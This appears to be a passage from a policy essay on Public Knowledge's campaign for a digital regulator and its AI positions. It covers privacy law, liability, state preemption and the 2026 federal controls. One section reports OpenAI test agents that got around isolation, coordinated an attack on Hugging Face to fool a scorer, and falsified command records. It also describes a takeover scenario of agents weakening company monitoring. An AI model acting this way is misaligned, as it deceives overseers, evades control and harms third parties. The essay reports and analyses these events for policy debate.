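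The dispute grew sharper in April 2026, when the FCC began an early review of the licenses of eight television stations owned by ABC, whose programs Trump dislikes. ABC called the review retaliation. Carr answered that broadcasters use valuable public airwaves for free and must serve the public interest in return, as Noveck reported in *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC* (2026).

That is awkward for Public Knowledge, because Feld's book also rests on the "public interest", a phrase he chose knowing that conservatives found it vague. An official whom Lewis accuses of intimidation now uses the same phrase. The regulator that Lewis described to the Senate would also have overseen how platforms moderate posts, though only by requiring openness and fair procedures. A president who can dismiss its members at will could try to stretch even that limited power.

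Feld's safeguard gives the group a partial answer. If states, other federal agencies and private plaintiffs keep their powers, consumers still have protection even if a regulator is misused. This helps when an agency refuses to act, but does little for a company that an agency singles out. The objection also applies to every federal regulator. The president now controls the FTC too, so giving it the new powers would be no safer.

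At a workshop the group held in July 2024, some experts preferred an executive agency, which might act faster, and some suggested a research body without enforcement powers. The research body would give a president much less power to abuse. It would also be fairly close to what Clough proposed in 2018, but would give up most of what Feld and Lewis wanted. Feld and Kimmelman attended a summit on the subject in February 2026. The resulting agenda, Lenhart and Ramzanali's *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator* (2026), still lists capture, overlap with other agencies and protection from changes of administration as open questions.

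### The commission bills

Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced the first Digital Platform Commission Act on May 12, 2022. Peter Welch of Vermont, then in the House, introduced his own version a week later. Public Knowledge applauded both bills.

Bennet and Welch, by then a senator too, reintroduced their bill on May 18, 2023, two days after Altman's hearing and Slaiman's letter. Axios (2023) reported that Bennet's idea had gained momentum from the hearing and that the new version dealt with AI more explicitly. The bill provided for five commissioners who could investigate companies, write rules and impose fines. According to Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023), the sponsors extended the definition of an "algorithmic process" to include content that algorithms generate, and required certain platforms to carry out audits and public risk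 assessments. The senators therefore linked platforms and AI in the same week as Public Knowledge did. Both were probably responding to the same sudden interest in AI, and there's no evidence that either copied the other.

Later in 2023, Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, proposed their own commission. Neither their bill nor Bennet's advanced. Welch and Bennet revived theirs in September 2026, as Keith described in *Sens. Welch, Bennet Bill Would Create 'Digital FCC'* (2026). The nickname "Digital FCC" may not help the bill, given what has happened to the FCC. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

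Public Knowledge was still campaigning for the agency in 2026. On February 9 Lewis joined a conference panel whose members favored a new agency for the digital economy over giving the work to the FCC or the FTC, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists* (2026). Lewis said that AI affects energy, water, privacy, copyright and free speech, and that states had acted because the federal government had not.

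Democrats made large gains in the November 2026 elections, so Congress may be more receptive to a future bill, although Trump could veto it. But that bill may not be the one Public Knowledge wants. Marwick reported in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (2026) that Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, called for a federal agency to regulate frontier AI models. Sunstein's commission would also be for AI, with no mention of platforms.

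## What Lewis has said about AI, and the group's position since

Lewis set out his views on AI most fully in the autumn of 2023. On November 8 he took part in the AI Insight Forum on privacy and liability, one of a series of invited discussions that Senators Chuck Schumer, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young held that year. In his written statement, Lewis (2023) thanked four colleagues, including Harold Feld and John Bergmayer, for their contributions, so the statement probably reflects Public Knowledge's position as much as his own.

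He told the senators that AI could change society for the better, but only with appropriate regulation, and that a comprehensive federal privacy law should come first. He pointed out that the Biden administration, trade associations and Schumer himself had also called for one. Congress could start from the ADPPA, the bipartisan House bill of 2022.

### What a privacy law would do about AI

The ADPPA began with data minimization, the rule that a company may collect and use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. A pharmacy app that collects prescriptions to refill them, for instance, would have trouble justifying their use to train an unrelated chatbot. Lewis thought that businesses would know from clear limits which data they could train on, and that hackers couldn't steal data that nobody had collected. Consumers would no longer have to protect themselves by reading privacy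 policies and clicking through consent menus.

The rule is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because almost any data might help with some future task. The ADPPA also exempted most publicly available information, which includes much of the web text that chatbots learn from. It would have had more effect on the private data that platforms hold, such as messages, locations and purchases.

People would also have had the right to see, correct and delete their data. Lewis called deletion "an especially powerful tool" for AI because it gives companies a reason not to collect too much. He said Europeans could already ask companies to delete their data from AI systems. He didn't say how far the right to deletion should go. A company can easily delete a person's record from its database, but a trained model doesn't store each record separately, so removing what the model learned from it may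 mean training the model again.

Lewis argued that the largest companies collect enormous amounts of data on their own platforms and use it to build better products, which bring in more users and more data. Start-ups generally have to get data from intermediaries. He thought a privacy law would weaken the large companies' advantage, but he acknowledged that it wouldn't solve every problem. He also wanted rules to make services work together and to stop platforms from favoring their own products.

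This is the least convincing part of his case for the bill. If start-ups depend on intermediaries for data, limits on selling and transferring it could hurt them more than a large company that never needs to buy any. Whether the law helped competition would depend on how strictly it limited large platforms' use of data they had collected themselves.

The bill's civil rights provisions apply more directly to AI. Lewis listed four, which made clear that existing civil rights protections cover new technologies, prohibited algorithmic bias, and required companies to assess the impact of their systems and audit them for bias. A model trained on past decisions can repeat the discrimination in them even if nobody intends it, and a rejected applicant usually has no way to find out, but an audit would at least require the company to check.

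### Liability and the landlord's screening tool

Lewis told the senators that Public Knowledge had no comprehensive proposal on liability, but he suggested three steps.

The first was to look at the harm and ask whether existing law already covers it. He supported an April 2023 pledge by the FTC and other agencies to enforce civil rights, competition and consumer protection law when companies use AI. He also thought courts could apply existing copyright law, and warned against changes that would mostly benefit a few large rights holders. His group thinks Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what their users post, does not protect companies for what their own AI generates.

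The second step was to hold the companies that develop and deploy AI, rather than its users, responsible for structural harms. People who use AI maliciously or negligently should still be held responsible for doing so. But users mostly can't see how a system works. The companies are in the best position to find and fix a problem because they may be the only ones with access to the model, its training data and its test results.

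The third step was to give whichever agency oversees AI enough money, staff and expertise to do it. Lewis preferred the digital regulator that his group had long proposed, and gave it these duties:

- oversee algorithmic decision-making, AI systems and the platforms that incorporate them
- help other agencies understand AI as they apply their own laws to it
- support audits and researchers' access to data
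- keep best practices up to date
- develop "safe harbors" where appropriate, meaning conditions under which a company is protected from liability

Suppose that a landlord buys a tool that scores rental applicants. A screening company made the tool, but built it on a general-purpose model from a large AI developer. It turns out to give Black applicants lower scores than white applicants with the same income and payment history. (This case is invented.)

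Lewis's first step works well here. The Fair Housing Act already forbids racial discrimination in renting, so Congress doesn't need to pass a new AI law to make the conduct illegal, although lawyers have disputed whether the act covers a company that only supplies the score. His second step protects the applicants, and perhaps the landlord, who can't inspect the model. But the landlord also uses the tool and profits from it, so a court could treat the landlord as a deployer too.

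It's much less clear how to divide responsibility between the developer and the screening company. The developer knows what went into the model but may never have heard of this tool, while the screening company can test the scores but can't see the training data. The bias could come from either firm's data, or from a combination that neither tested. Lewis's principle that liability should fall on whoever can best detect and prevent the harm applies to both. He said the answer would probably depend on the facts of each case and that Congress should give judges guidelines, but he didn't propose any.

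A safe harbor would make this choice more important. If the regulator protected screening companies that passed an annual audit, a rejected applicant might have to sue the developer, which could reply that it never intended its model for housing. Courts could instead let the applicant recover damages from either company and let the two companies divide the amount between them. That would protect the applicant better, but Lewis's statement doesn't say whether he would support it.

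### The Harvard interview

Lewis was less formal in an interview for Harvard's Social Impact Review, published in early November 2023 after an October 20 panel there. The interviewer, Macpherson, worked for him at Public Knowledge, and the published text was edited. The interview is a good source for what Lewis wanted to say, but Macpherson didn't press him on it.

He said the group had once been "techno-optimists" and was now cautiously optimistic. It did not think in terms of AI policy alone, he said, because AI has many uses, each with its own risks and benefits. He wanted targeted, incremental rules for particular applications, "not bans or restrictions on the technology itself". He said Congress could begin with risk assessments, tests for bias, openness about automated decisions, and data access for researchers. He also said the European Union was taking the lead with its AI Act, and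 he wanted researchers to study whether a public AI resource could compete with the largest companies.

Seven leading AI firms had recently made voluntary commitments to the White House. Lewis acknowledged that nearly every developer had published principles, and that these would largely govern AI until the government wrote rules. But he expected companies to trade off these principles daily against growth and profit, and bad actors to get around them. He said some of the companies and people were the same ones whose voluntary standards had failed to protect privacy or stop harassment on social media.

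Earlier in the interview, Macpherson asked Lewis whether he was "not buying into" the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. Lewis said some of those who warned of it were "disingenuous". He thought they wanted to raise the value of their companies and persuade Congress to be wary of more basic regulation. He didn't want the industry's fixation on "purely speculative harms" to distract from the risks of systems already in use.

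### Testing "purely speculative harms"

Lewis accused only some of the people who issued such warnings, and their warnings could be true even if they were self-interested. Others had no obvious commercial motive. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, were not running AI companies when they signed a May 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

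The argument about extinction risk is roughly that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people without knowing how to control what those systems pursue. A system with almost any goal has some reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down, because both help it reach the goal. If it became capable enough, people might not be able to stop it. The fact that this has never happened is a weak objection, because nobody can wait for an example of extinction before acting. Lewis makes a better point about priorities, which is that Congress has limited attention and biased or invasive systems were already hurting people in 2023.

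In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other during a test of hacking ability. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

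The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their assigned task. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified the record of some commands, though only in small tests.

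There is now some evidence that AI systems might work together against their developer's wishes and try to hide it. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that they wanted to hurt people. The investigators didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced the behavior.

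Cotra, one of the three investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. She stresses that this is her personal view. She expects agents will soon be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, and might eventually control the development of later systems. By then, governments and armies might depend on them.

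Readers of her post raised reasonable doubts. One asked why OpenAI hadn't cut off the agents' internet access. Another suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task, but a system that does harm in single-minded pursuit of a task is much of what people worry about. Still, the path to a takeover that Cotra describes has several steps that haven't happened, and extinction would require a further one. The incident makes Lewis's phrase look too dismissive, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is.

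It also shows a gap in his preference for rules on how AI is used. OpenAI was still testing these agents, so there was no landlord, hospital or other customer whose use a rule could cover. His liability steps would still let Hugging Face hold the developer responsible, but only after the break-in. Preventing the break-in would have required rules on how companies develop and test AI.

The incident mostly supports Lewis on voluntary standards. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, OpenAI had no obligation to publish this much detail. It chose to let the investigators in, set the dates they could examine, and could redact non-public information from their report, although the investigators say they noted any removals that mattered to their conclusions.

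Others have also shared his suspicion of motives. In July 2026 nearly 1,400 technology workers, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to plan for a coordinated slowdown. Platformer reports that investors called this an attempt by the winners to capture regulation. When leaders of three large AI firms seemed to agree in September that development should be slower, the legal scholar John Palfrey welcomed it but doubted that anything would change. Palfrey (2026), in *Holding up more voices in this big week*, described the promises as "just words from corporate actors". A slowdown could protect the leading firms from competitors. But Lewis thought such warnings were meant to avoid regulation, and that is an unlikely motive for asking the government to restrain one's own best product.

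### The Senate roadmap and state AI laws

In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap based on their forums. In a Public Knowledge statement, Lewis welcomed its attention to bias, workers, deepfakes and a comprehensive privacy law, and hoped the process had left senators better informed. But he thought it did too little to stop early leaders from becoming AI monopolies. He also objected that it never mentioned fair use, the copyright rule that allows some uses of a work without permission.

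His third complaint was that the roadmap had no plan for lasting oversight. He again asked for an expert regulator, this time with authority "to regulate the development of artificial intelligence". That sounds broader than the rules on applications he had favored at Harvard, and might cover the kind of testing that went wrong at OpenAI, but it's a single phrase in a press statement that he didn't explain.

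After that, the group's best-documented positions on AI come from Nat Purser, whom it promoted to senior policy advocate in the autumn of 2025. The promotion added AI to her existing work on broadband. In the announcement, Lewis praised her political skill and said he expected her to advance the public interest in AI policy, but he did not say what that policy should be.

That November, a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked. It would have set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, and let the Commerce Department withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered "onerous". Purser said in a Public Knowledge statement that the group could agree with President Trump's wish for one federal standard, but that only Congress could enact it. Purser added that states had acted where Congress had failed to, and that the president could not overrule them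 by decree.

Trump signed a revised order in December. According to CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* (2025), the order put more emphasis on working with Congress and said the administration would not seek to displace state laws on children's safety, data centers and some other subjects. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, suggested that the federal government could override state AI laws through its power over interstate commerce. Bergmayer answered that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time", as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). He cited a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld California's restrictions on the sale of pork.

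There is a serious case for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. TechNet, an association of technology executives, complained that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, creating "a maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements". Only a little over 100 of those bills became law, but CSIS also considers preemption a worthwhile goal, because differing state privacy laws already burden small businesses and start-ups in particular. It objects to overriding the states before Congress has passed anything to replace their laws, and sees little evidence so far that state laws have slowed AI.

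An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes a stronger argument. A developer can't train a separate model for each state, so if California regulates training and developers comply, its rules in effect bind the whole country, including voters who have no say in them. This argument doesn't extend to every AI law. For example, a state can regulate how its own landlords screen tenants without affecting landlords elsewhere.

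Purser's next proposal allows for that distinction. In *Preemption Isn’t Governance. We Need a Federal Framework for AI*, which appeared by the end of March, Purser (2026) accepted that a patchwork of state laws can make compliance difficult. She argued that Congress should displace state law only on issues where it enacts strong federal protections. Congress could then set one national rule for training and leave tenant screening to the states, though this example is not hers.

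This is consistent with what Lewis told the senators in 2023, since the ADPPA would have replaced many state privacy laws with a federal one. The group has been willing to give up state protections for federal ones it considers good enough. Agreeing on what is good enough is difficult, and vague wording would leave judges to decide much of that. According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, the White House's preemption proposal relies on terms such as "undue burden" that have no settled meaning in this area of law.

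Lewis himself has no known statement from 2025 or 2026 on AI liability, voluntary standards or extinction. At the February 2026 panel he spoke about the breadth of AI's effects and the states' reasons for acting, but that doesn't show whether he still holds his 2023 views on liability, standards or extinction. He may well have changed his mind about some of them, particularly since the Hugging Face attack.

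### The federal arrangements of 2026

The federal government has begun to control access to the most advanced models, but not in the way Lewis proposed. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a "voluntary framework" for such models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment*, the order provides for a classified assessment of the models' hacking abilities and for "trusted partners" who get early access. Government agencies run both processes internally.

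Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and released it more widely only after the administration approved, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The center is a liberal think tank, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the program a de facto licensing regime. By October the administration had still not published the framework. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

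With these arrangements, officials responded to a new technology within weeks, without waiting for Congress, which is one thing Lewis wanted from a regulator. But the arrangements can keep a model off the market altogether, the kind of restriction on the technology itself that he opposed in 2023. They also focus on hacking and national security, and would not help applicants rejected by a biased screening tool or people who want a company to delete their data.

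The legal basis also differs. Lewis wanted Congress to create the agency and define its powers, whereas the Center for American Progress says the president took control of releases without explicit authority from Congress. It worries that he could use secret decisions to favor a political ally or punish a company he dislikes. Since the president can now dismiss the heads of most agencies, an agency like the one Lewis described would not be safe from such abuse either. But the agency would normally have to publish its rules, which companies could challenge in court.

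The center accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review when that happens. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, called a House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier models. Public Knowledge has a broader subject in mind, and in April 2026 it was still asking supporters on its homepage to tell Congress to create a digital regulator.
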